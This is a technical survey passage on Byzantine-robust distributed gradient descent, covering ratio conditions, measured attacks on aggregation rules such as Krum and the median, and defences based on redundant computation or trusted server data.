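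To see why this is necessary, suppose there are 18 honest workers and two adversaries, and 16 of the honest workers have a different joint minimum from all 18. The adversaries can invent losses with the same minimum as those 16. The server then cannot distinguish the case where the original 18 are honest from the case where the 16 and the two adversaries are, and the correct minimum is different in each case.

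Under 2f-redundancy with at least one possible adversary, leaving out any one honest worker must not move the minimum. Every honest gradient is therefore zero there, so the honest workers agree at the minimum. This agreement does not guarantee redundancy, which also requires the losses of every group of n − 2f honest workers to determine the minimum. In the example with five possible adversaries and ten flat losses, the honest workers agree at their minimum, but the ten flat losses alone do not determine where it is.

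Redundancy holds if all workers' data come from the same distribution and each worker's loss is an average over that whole distribution. If each worker has only a finite sample, the minima of their losses usually differ slightly. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that workers can also hold different data, as long as the data of any n − 2f honest workers are enough to solve the problem. For example, sensors could observe the same object from different positions. Measurement noise breaks redundancy, however. Liu and colleagues call exact recovery in practical distributed learning "an extremely difficult (if not impossible) goal".

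They therefore introduce an approximate version, in which the minima of the two groups may be up to ε apart. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the smallest ε for which this holds, and that an error of 2ε is always achievable.

Suppose ten workers hold 4s, ten hold 6s, and any two of the 20 may turn adversarial. The minimum shifts most when two 6s are removed from a group of ten 4s and eight 6s. It moves from 4.89 to 4.75, so ε is about 0.14. The trimmed mean achieves this accuracy because it always brings the model between the average of the 16 lowest honest numbers and the average of the 16 highest.

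### Limiting the most distant worker

The floor also depends on how one measures the differences between honest workers. G² limits the average squared difference, so a few honest workers may still be far from the rest. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, assume instead that every honest worker's gradient lies within a distance ζ of the mean. They prove that the smallest achievable squared gradient is then of order (f/n)²ζ², compared with (f/n)G² when only the average squared difference is limited.

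The improvement is possible because a small group of workers can no longer move the honest mean much. If a tenth of the workers are each within ζ of that mean, leaving them out moves it by at most about ζ/9. In the example with nine 4s, nine 6s and two adversaries, G and ζ are both 1. The trimmed mean left a squared gradient of about 0.016, much closer to (f/n)² = 0.01 than to f/n = 0.1.

If we ignore constants, the new bound is lower when f/n is less than (G/ζ)². In a group of 20 workers where 19 have random samples of all the data and one has images of only one class, ζ would be much larger than G. If every worker instead had images from two random classes, ζ and G would be closer, even though the workers' data would still differ greatly. For several neural networks, Murata and colleagues measured ζ at about one to three times G. At three times G, their bound is lower only if fewer than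 one in nine workers is adversarial.

Momentum Screening keeps a worker's momentum vector only if at least half of all the vectors lie within a chosen distance of it, then averages the vectors it keeps. The server doesn't need to know f, but the operator has to estimate ζ because the theory sets the distance in proportion to it. Assuming a constant limit on every worker's difference is stricter than assuming one on the average difference, so this assumption fails for least-squares regression too.

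## What measured training runs show about the conditions

Researchers can check the ratio conditions by measuring the noise-to-signal ratio r while a model trains. In the attacked runs where they measured r, it was almost always above the published thresholds. Some of those runs failed and others were barely affected. Median-type rules have also failed in runs with no adversaries.

### The condition in 400 attacked runs

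El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained two small image classifiers. The first had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, using 51 workers with 83 images each per step. The second had about 1.3 million parameters and sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, using 25 workers with 50 images each per step. In both cases, all honest workers drew from the same data. In the MNIST test where each worker had images of only one digit, training broke down when about a quarter of the workers were adversaries.

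For each classifier, they varied the attack (*A Little Is Enough* or *Fall of Empires*), the aggregation rule (Krum, the coordinate-wise median or Bulyan), the number of adversaries (nearly half or nearly a quarter of the workers), the learning rate, and whether the server or the workers applied momentum. Their version of Krum averaged the n − f − 2 vectors with the lowest scores. Bulyan cannot tolerate adversaries making up nearly half of the workers, so 80 combinations remained. They ran each one five times with different random seeds, for 400 attacked runs, and added 40 runs with ordinary averaging and no attack.

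In 394 of the 400 attacked runs, the published condition never held. In the other six, all on CIFAR-10, it held for at most four of the 3,000 steps. The ratio was often 10 to 100 times too high to satisfy the condition.

A single range cannot describe every rule, because the thresholds differ so much. The formulas give these limits on r:

| Classifier | n | f | Krum and Bulyan, published | Median, published | Best possible for any rule |
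|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 12 | 0.0018 | 0.026 | 2.25 |
| MNIST | 51 | 24 | 0.000032 (Krum only) | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 5 | 0.0079 | 0.050 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 11 | 0.00029 (Krum only) | 0.071 | 0.27 |

With five adversaries among 25 workers, a ratio ten times the median's threshold would be 0.5. The trimmed mean still guarantees progress at that ratio, since its limit is 3. A ratio 100 times the median's threshold would be 5, and then no rule could guarantee progress in every round. Many of the violations may therefore reflect loose proofs more than excessive noise, and a count of violations does not distinguish between these causes.

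Half of the attacked runs used worker momentum, which is meant to lower r. At least 194 of those 200 runs never met the condition either.

The measured runs used batch sizes, models and numbers of workers close to those in the two papers that introduced the attacks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer that the conditions probably failed in those papers' experiments too, and note that Baruch and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. If so, the attacks succeeded in runs that the convergence theorems do not cover, and therefore did not refute the theorems.

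### Which attacks succeeded

The results depended strongly on the attack and, for one of the two, on the number of adversaries. With momentum at the server, they were:

| Attack | Classifier | Nearly half adversarial | Nearly a quarter adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fall of Empires* | MNIST | Krum's model useless after 30 steps, median's much less damaged | No visible effect on Krum or Bulyan |
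| *Fall of Empires* | CIFAR-10 | About 10% accuracy with Krum, 20% with the median | Almost no effect |
| *A Little Is Enough* | MNIST | About as harmful as with a quarter | About 15 points of accuracy lost |
| *A Little Is Enough* | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy barely reached 20% | About as harmful as with half |

With ten classes, 10% is no better than guessing.

Arithmetic explains why *Fall of Empires* needs so many adversaries against this version of Krum. Each false worker sent −0.1 times the estimated gradient. With 24 adversaries among 51 workers, Krum averages 25 vectors, so if it selects all the false ones, only one honest vector is left. The average is then about (1 − 24 × 0.1)/25 = −0.056 times the gradient, which points the wrong way. With 12 adversaries, Krum averages 37 vectors, at least 25 of them honest. Even if it selects all 12 false vectors, the average is about 0.64 times the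 gradient, so training is slower but still moves in the right direction. Karimireddy and colleagues also used 11 adversaries among 25 workers to amplify this attack, but five for the other attacks they tested.

*A Little Is Enough* did as much damage with 12 adversaries as with 24, which is harder to explain. In both cases, the adversaries shifted their vectors by 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate. If the noise is normally distributed, this moves the median of 51 values by about 1.4 standard deviations with 24 adversaries and by about 0.4 with 12. The damage may have been equal because r was high enough for even the smaller error to outweigh the gradient.

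The condition is sufficient for a guarantee, so a run that violates it has no guarantee but may still succeed. The clearest examples are the 120 runs with *Fall of Empires* in which nearly a quarter of the workers were adversaries. At most six of these runs met the condition at any step, yet the attack did little or no harm in most settings. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the literature contained no necessary conditions, which left the sufficient one as the only theoretical test of whether a rule is resilient. The best possible limit on r does not provide a necessary condition for a run to succeed, because it concerns only the worst case.

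Almost no runs in these experiments met the condition, so the experiments also cannot show how well it protects a run that does. Testing that would require both runs that meet the condition, for example by using much larger batches, and runs that don't.

A low ratio is not necessarily a good sign, either. When an attack ruined a model, r fell to low values, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe as the mark of a very successful attack. In the example with the data points 4 and 6, if adversaries push the model to x = 1,000, the honest workers send 994 or 996, so r is about 0.000001 although the model is terrible. If a defence succeeds, r usually grows, as it does near any noisy minimum.

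### Accuracy with momentum at the workers

Moving momentum from the server to the workers raised accuracy in every attacked setting except Krum against *Fall of Empires* with nearly half the workers adversarial. The gains ranged from about 5 percentage points on MNIST to about 50 on CIFAR-10 when the median was used against *A Little Is Enough*. On MNIST with 12 adversaries, the same attack lowered Bulyan's accuracy by about 15 points with server momentum but only about 1 with worker momentum.

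Even in the exceptional setting, momentum at the workers kept Krum's MNIST model from becoming completely useless, and the median gained 15 to 25 points. Momentum may have helped Krum so little because of which vectors Krum selects. Averaging over time makes the honest vectors more alike, but if Krum still selects all 24 false vectors and one honest one, their average points the wrong way. Momentum can help only if it reduces the noise enough for Krum to reject the false vectors.

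Lower learning rates made the attacks less harmful in several settings and lowered r until training was close to convergence, as the theory of momentum predicts. However, El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose the lower rate to minimize the damage from attacks without losing much accuracy when there were none. An operator who does not know which attack to expect may not find such a good rate.

In the 2021 version of the study, El Mhamdi and colleagues expanded the tests to six rules and 736 configurations, each run five times (3,680 runs in total). Where an attack had lowered the highest accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum always raised it, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. This measure takes the best accuracy at any point in a run, so it favours runs that learn something and then collapse. An operator could still use the best version of such a model, but would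 have to test the model regularly on trustworthy data to find it.

The improvement shows that reducing r can be worthwhile even if r stays above the published threshold, where the guarantee does not hold, because the damage that adversaries can do varies gradually with the noise.

### Batch sizes large enough for the thresholds

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, looked for the smallest batch that would satisfy a rule's condition. They measured √r, the standard deviation of the noise divided by the length of the gradient, over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier. They compared its average with the thresholds of Multi-Krum and minimum-diameter averaging, for one and for five adversaries. Their threshold of 0.08 for Multi-Krum with 18 workers and five adversaries means that r must be below about 0.007.

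Multi-Krum did not meet its condition at any batch size tested, up to 256 images per worker. Minimum-diameter averaging met its own condition with 32 images per worker when there was one adversary, but with five adversaries, even 256 images were not enough.

The failure with five adversaries says more about the noise than Multi-Krum's failure does. The condition they use for minimum-diameter averaging is

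r < ((n − f)/(2f))².

The best possible limit for any rule is n/f − 2. Subtracting it from the right-hand side of the condition gives (n/f − 3)²/4, which is never negative, so any ratio that violates the condition is also at or above the best possible limit. With five adversaries, even 256 images per worker left the average r too high for any rule to guarantee progress in every round, so a better proof or rule would not have helped.

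For the same reason, meeting this condition does not ensure safety. With one adversary among 18 workers, it allows r to reach 72, but no rule can guarantee progress when r is above 16. The condition is also twice as permissive as the version that Guerraoui and colleagues list for the same rule. Even that stricter version can fail when the noise is skewed.

The comparison gives a rough estimate of r if there were 18 workers throughout and r is inversely proportional to the batch size. With 256 images, r must have been above 1.7, because the condition for five adversaries failed. With 32 images, it must have been below 72, because the condition for one adversary held. Scaling the second bound to 256 images gives a range of about 1.7 to 9 at that batch size. The best rules could tolerate one adversary with r in that range. Multi-Krum's published condition for five adversaries would require r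 to be at least 240 times lower, so each worker would need more than 62,000 images per step. CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets in the study, contains only 60,000 images.

In separate runs with 20 workers, El Mhamdi and colleagues tested minimum-diameter averaging against the *A Little Is Enough* attack. The attack had a clear effect only when more than a fifth of the workers were adversarial. With eight adversaries, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%, and larger batches reduced the damage. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the loss to the violated condition, which is plausible because no rule can guarantee progress against eight adversaries among 20 workers if r is above 0.5. But the model still reached about 40% accuracy, so it can learn a good deal even where no guarantee is possible.

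### Failures with no adversaries

The ratio r measures how much honest gradients vary but not the shape of their distribution. For rules that estimate a central value, the shape can matter as much as the variance.

Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate this with an odd number of honest workers who each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is zero, but Krum, the median and Bulyan return +1 or −1 however many workers there are, while the average would approach zero as workers were added. This error alone does not prevent convergence, because +1 and −1 are equally likely outputs and a decreasing learning rate would average them out.

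When the data are slightly imbalanced, the same noise biases the result. Suppose the data points z are +1 with probability 51% and −1 otherwise, and the loss is ½(x − z)². The minimum is at the mean, 0.02. If each worker draws one point and the server takes the median of the gradients, the model settles at about 0.16 with 101 workers and at about 0.95 with 10,001. Adding honest workers makes the result worse because the majority of their points is then more likely to be +1.

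Karimireddy and colleagues' skewed distribution has a single peak, a mean of 1.5, a median of about 1.26 and a variance of 0.75. Its probability density is 3/z⁴ for values z of at least 1, so very large values are possible but rare. Normally distributed data with the same mean and variance would have a median of 1.5, so training with the median would find the right answer. The ratio r is the same for both datasets at every x, so no condition based on r alone can distinguish the normal data, where training with the median works, from the skewed data, where it fails.

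The median of a distribution is never more than one standard deviation from its mean, so with many honest workers and no adversaries, the median points the right way whenever r is below 1, whatever the shape of the noise. In the skewed example, the median is only 0.28 standard deviations from the mean, so it points the right way until r reaches about 13. With symmetric noise, there is no such limit.

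Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the problem on real images, using a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before it, in both the training and the test data. They shuffled the training data among 16 honest workers, who each used one image per step. With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy stopped at about 75%, the combined share of the two most common classes. The models had learned only those two classes, so they would score about 20% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit.

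Once a model recognizes the two common classes, the workers that draw examples of them send gradients close to zero. On average, only four of the 16 workers draw an example of another class, and more than half of the 16 do so in fewer than 1% of rounds. The median-type rules therefore treat the gradients that could still improve the model as outliers.

The trimmed mean and centred clipping avoided this problem because rare gradients still contribute to their results. How much they contribute to the trimmed mean depends on how many values it drops, since dropping as many as possible turns it into the median. An operator who drops more values to prepare for many adversaries therefore risks losing the rare classes even if no adversary appears.

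Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that medians and Krum may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly normal, but advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks. A larger batch reduces the variance and usually makes the distribution more symmetric. As long as the noise is not too heavy-tailed, the gap between the mean and the median shrinks roughly as 1/b for batches of b examples, while the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√b.

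### Measurements on larger models

All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Newer experiments with attacks often use similar tasks. In 2026, for example, Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, one, two or four of them adversarial, and reported test accuracy.

Researchers do measure the same kind of noise in larger models, but for a different purpose, which is to choose an efficient batch size. The gradient noise scale is the variance of a gradient computed on one example, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If the noise scale is N, a worker that averages b examples has

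r = N/b.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes how to measure r in OLMo, a family of open language models, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. The true gradient is unknown, and an average over a limited number of examples contains noise that makes it longer than the true gradient, so using its length directly would underestimate r. If the true r is 100, the average of 20 workers' gradients would give a value of only about 17.

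The method avoids this error by comparing two batch sizes, 1 and 64. The expected squared length of a gradient averaged over b examples is

‖∇Q(x)‖² + S/b,

where S is the variance for one example. Measuring the squared length at both sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns. If the results were 101 and 2.56, for example, the squared gradient would be 1 and S would be 100. The measurements on OLMo average both estimates over 4,096 batches before dividing one by the other, because a single batch would give a very unreliable ratio. *OpenGNS* (2026) is an open dataset of noise scales for vision, language and diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

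These measurements make it possible to apply the theory to a large model without attacking it. Since r must be below n/f − 2 for the best rules, each worker needs

b > N f/(n − 2f)

examples per step. With five adversaries among 50 workers, each batch has to be larger than an eighth of the noise scale, so the batches of all 50 workers together have to exceed six times the noise scale. In general, the combined batch must be more than f times the noise scale. Without adversaries, the noise scale is a rough guide to where larger batches stop being efficient, so a guarantee against several adversaries would push training well beyond that point unless momentum reduced the noise first.

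The required batch size is also likely to change during training. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the largest batch that could be used efficiently grew as training went on, so a batch that satisfies the condition early in a run may be too small later. The noise scale depends only on the variance, so it cannot show whether a language model's gradients are skewed enough to bias a median.

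## Methods that avoid the condition and what they assume instead

The limits on how many adversaries an aggregation rule can tolerate hold because the server can receive vectors that fit two different sets of honest workers equally well. This argument rests on three premises:

- The server has no information about the gradient apart from what the workers send.
- Each gradient comes from only one worker, so honest vectors differ from one another.
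- The guarantee has to hold however the adversaries behave.

The server may be able to tell honest workers from adversarial ones if it has trustworthy data of its own or if several workers compute each gradient.

### Majority votes on identical gradients

Honest workers that compute a gradient from the same examples at the same x get identical results, so r is zero among them. The training system in *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) relies on this, and its server assigns every gradient to 2f + 1 workers. At most f of the copies are false, so at least f + 1 agree, and a majority vote recovers the gradient exactly, however noisy it is.

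Training therefore produces the same model as it would without adversaries. Every convergence proof for ordinary SGD carries over, with no ratio condition and no error floor caused by adversaries. The method tolerates any f below n/2, and different workers may be adversarial in each round. However, the copies from honest workers must match exactly, and different types of processor may round results differently.

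Chen and colleagues prove that 2f + 1 copies are also necessary, since a vote among only 2f could be tied.

With 51 workers and f = 12 possible adversaries, 2f + 1 = 25 workers must compute each gradient. If a round uses 5,100 examples, each worker would process 100 without redundancy. In the simplest scheme, two groups of 25 workers take half of the examples each, and one worker is left over. Everyone in a group computes the same sum, so each worker processes 2,550 examples. (The paper's text describes 2f + 1 groups, but its assignment matrix has groups of 2f + 1 workers, which is what the majority vote requires.) A second scheme uses all 51 workers and arranges 51 shares of 100 examples in a circle. Each worker sends a weighted sum of the gradients from 25 neighbouring shares, and the server can then locate the false vectors and solve for the total. Each worker processes 2,500 examples,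 so the 51 workers together cover about as many different examples as two workers would without redundancy.

For the same computation, larger batches would reduce the error in a single round by about as much as the redundant scheme does. If each worker processed 2,500 different examples and the server used a trimmed mean, the adversaries could move the result from the honest average by an expected squared distance of at most 0.44σ₁²/2,500, or about σ₁²/5,600, where σ₁² is the noise variance for one example. The redundant scheme averages 5,100 different examples, so its expected squared error is σ₁²/5,100. But the redundant scheme's error cancels over many rounds, while the trimmed mean's bias does not. Worker momentum can also remove that bias, but only if the same workers remain adversarial throughout.

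In practice, the slowdown depends on how much of each round is spent computing gradients. Chen and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-152 with 45 workers, five of them adversarial. Majority votes increased the time spent computing gradients from 1.6 to about 21 seconds per round, but the whole round only went from 30 to 68 seconds because communication took most of the time. With the geometric median, a round took 254 seconds, of which the server spent 212 finding the median.

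### Fewer copies, and workers that only fail to answer

The server can halve the number of copies by computing a few gradients itself. In the scheme from *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024), f + 1 copies are enough, and the server computes at most f gradients. At least one of the f + 1 copies comes from an honest worker, so if all of them agree, they are correct. If two copies disagree, the server asks for enough detail to find a single disputed gradient and computes it, which exposes at least one adversary.

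With 51 workers and 12 adversaries, this requires 13 copies instead of 25, and the server computes up to 12 gradients itself. The same reasoning works even if all but one of the workers are adversarial. The lower bound of 2f + 1 copies does not apply here because it assumes that the server computes no gradients.

Two papers use redundancy against workers that are slow or fail to answer. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) recovers the exact gradient from the workers that respond. Munim and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding*, recover an approximate gradient from shorter messages. If failures are random, many of their schemes give the true gradient on average after rescaling, which is enough for SGD. Neither paper covers false gradients, which are harder to handle because a missing answer identifies the worker that failed, whereas an adversary can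 choose its errors to create a bias.

Redundancy suits a data centre, where the server distributes the data, but not workers with private data. If the workers were hospitals, 25 of them would need a copy of each patient record, or 13 with help from the server, which would also need access to the records. If a hospital keeps its records to itself, nobody else can compute its gradient to check it. A vote also can't detect false records, because honest workers would all compute the same wrong gradient from them.

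### Scoring vectors on the server's own data

A server with a few trustworthy examples can check the workers' vectors without recomputing them. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each vector u by

Q₀(x) − Q₀(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where Q₀ is the loss on a fresh sample of the server's data and ρ sets a penalty on long vectors. The score is high if a step along u lowers this loss. The server averages the n − b vectors with the highest scores, where b must be at least f. Only one worker has to be honest. In a test with 20 workers, 12 of which sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule tested that avoided divergence, although it scored vectors on just four images.

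For b = f, the bound on the average squared gradient in Zeno's theorem never falls below 2σ²/h. The size of the server's sample does not appear in the theorem, so Xie and colleagues conclude that one example is enough in theory. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in the proof. The proof averages over the server's random examples as if they did not affect the step, but the server used these examples to choose the vectors, so the chosen vectors fit them better than they fit the rest of the data.

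The example with the data points 4 and 6 shows that the theorem itself is false. Suppose one of two workers is honest and always sends the exact gradient, x − 5, so σ² is zero and the theorem predicts no floor. The other is an adversary that always sends 2, and the server scores both vectors on one data point. While x is between 4 and 6, the server picks the adversary's vector when it draws a 4, because that vector lowers x more, and the honest vector when it draws a 6. On average x falls, and with a low learning rate the model settles at 4 instead of 5. If the server draws 100 data points per round, the same attack moves the model only to about 4.86.

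The noise that matters is therefore the noise in the server's estimate. In some experiments by Xie and colleagues, one example was enough for this estimate, but the adversaries trained on wrong labels and did not try to exploit the score.

### A ratio condition for the server's estimate

The noise requirement is explicit in a method from Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. The server computes a gradient g₀ on a small, fixed set of clean examples. It accepts a worker's vector only if its distance from g₀ is at most ξ‖g₀‖, then averages the accepted vectors with g₀. If g₀ is a distance e from the true gradient, the error of this average is at most

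(1 + ξ)e + ξ‖∇Q(x)‖.

Progress is certain if this error bound is less than ‖∇Q(x)‖. In one experiment ξ was 0.27, which requires the squared error of the server's estimate, e², to be below about a third of the squared gradient. This condition does not involve n or f. If the squared noise in a gradient computed on one example is 10 times the squared gradient (r = 10), about 30 trusted examples are typically enough, but the number needed grows without limit as the gradient shrinks.

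The guarantee holds even if every worker is adversarial, but Cao and Lai note that it is no better than that for training on the trusted examples alone. For a strongly convex loss, both methods also end at the same model. The average of the accepted vectors is never further than ξ‖g₀‖ from g₀, so by the descent inequality, every sufficiently short step lowers the loss on the trusted examples until the model reaches the minimum of that loss. If the server's trusted examples are 45 copies of the number 4 and 55 of the number 6, the model ends at their mean, 5.1, whether or not the workers are honest.

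Honest workers can still make training faster. With 60 of 100 workers sending reversed gradients, Cao and Lai's method reached a given loss in 140 steps, while training on the trusted data alone took 300.

Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, prove a similar result without assuming convexity. Their server gives a vector weight only if its inner product with g₀ is large enough to ensure that a step along it lowers the trusted loss. They assume that

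‖g₀ − ∇Q(x)‖² ≤ a₀ + a₁‖∇Q(x)‖², with a₁ < 1.

As the learning rate falls and training gets longer, the bound on the average squared gradient approaches 2a₀/(1 − a₁). This limit is twice the floor for a rule with a robustness coefficient κ of 1, with the server's error in place of the workers' noise. Without trusted data, even the best rules have a higher κ once more than a third of the workers are adversarial. With trusted data, extra adversaries slow training but don't raise this limit, because they affect only the part of the bound that shrinks over time. That part is proportional to n/h. With 51 workers, n/h is 1.3 if 12 are adversarial and 51 if 50 are.

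Workers can also compress their vectors with random projections, which roughly preserve inner products. If the distortion is at most a fraction ε, a₁ must be below 1 − ε², so compression makes the condition stricter.

Molodtsov and colleagues' method, BANT, weights each vector by how much it lowers the trusted loss. They count the server as one of the honest workers and assume that each honest worker's exact gradient differs from the average by at most δ₁ + δ₂‖∇Q(x)‖², squared. The guarantees of the four methods are:

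| Method | Main assumption | Floor on the squared gradient | Largest f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | b ≥ f | 2σ²/h if b = f (proof incorrect) | n − 1 |
| Cao and Lai | Strongly convex loss | Depends on the error of g₀ | n |
| BANT | Convex trusted loss, δ₂ ≤ 1/12 | 3δ₁ plus a term of order 1/N for N trusted examples | n − 1 |
| Shestakov and colleagues | a₁ < 1 | 2a₀/(1 − a₁) | n − 1 |

### Where trusted data comes from

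A small trusted set can be enough in practice. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) rescales every worker's update to the length of the server's own update and weights it by the cosine of the angle between the two, or by zero if the cosine is negative. With fewer than 100 trusted examples and 60% of the workers adversarial, a classifier of handwritten digits had an error rate of 4%, the same as with plain averaging when there was no attack.

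Molodtsov and colleagues tested a harder case, using heart recordings from five hospitals and 100 trusted recordings from a public dataset. Four of the hospitals sent gradients that were reversed and halved in length. For detecting one type of irregular heartbeat, BANT's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.83 without an attack to 0.68 with it. FLTrust and Zeno scored below 0.13.

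The trusted data must resemble the workers' data, since adding more examples from the wrong distribution does not remove the server's bias. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) therefore divides workers into groups with similar data and checks each group separately, which requires a trusted node for every group. Sometimes suitable data is already available. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), for example, the provider had trained the first stage of an image model on clean data and kept 1,000 of the images to check later updates. The validator for the 72-billion-parameter language model used a similar check. But Ruan and colleagues point out that clean data is often unavailable to the server, so they study only servers without it.

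### Combining trusted data with many workers

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, show how a server can use the workers' vectors to learn more than it could from its own trusted data alone. The server looks for the few directions in which the received vectors vary most, since false vectors can do the most damage there. It uses its trusted data in those directions and the average of the remaining workers' vectors in all others.

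The number of trusted examples therefore barely needs to grow with the number of parameters d. In a linear regression test with 500 workers, 350 of them adversarial, 50 trusted examples were enough for models with 100 to 200 parameters, while Zeno and the method of Cao and Lai failed to converge reasonably. However, the adversaries in this test only sent random vectors. The theory also requires the number of workers to grow in proportion to d, which is impossible for a model with a billion parameters.

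The trusted data must also stay secret. An adversary that knew the server's estimate could replace half of the honest vectors with their mirror images across that estimate. The estimate would then lie midway between two equally plausible groups, and the server could do no better than use its own data.

Zhao and Wan's bounds also depend on whether the adversaries can choose which honest vectors to replace. If a fraction α of the workers is honest and the noise has a standard deviation of at most s in every direction, the smallest error that any method can guarantee with few trusted examples is of order s/α when the adversaries can choose, and s/√α when the replaced vectors are selected at random. With 10% honest workers, the second error is about three times smaller.

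*ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) restricts the adversaries further. It proves convergence for strongly convex losses with any number of adversaries, if the server uses its own data to give workers reputation scores and each adversary sends its true gradient multiplied by random noise. The proof does not cover an attack like *A Little Is Enough*, which adds a shift instead of multiplying the gradient.
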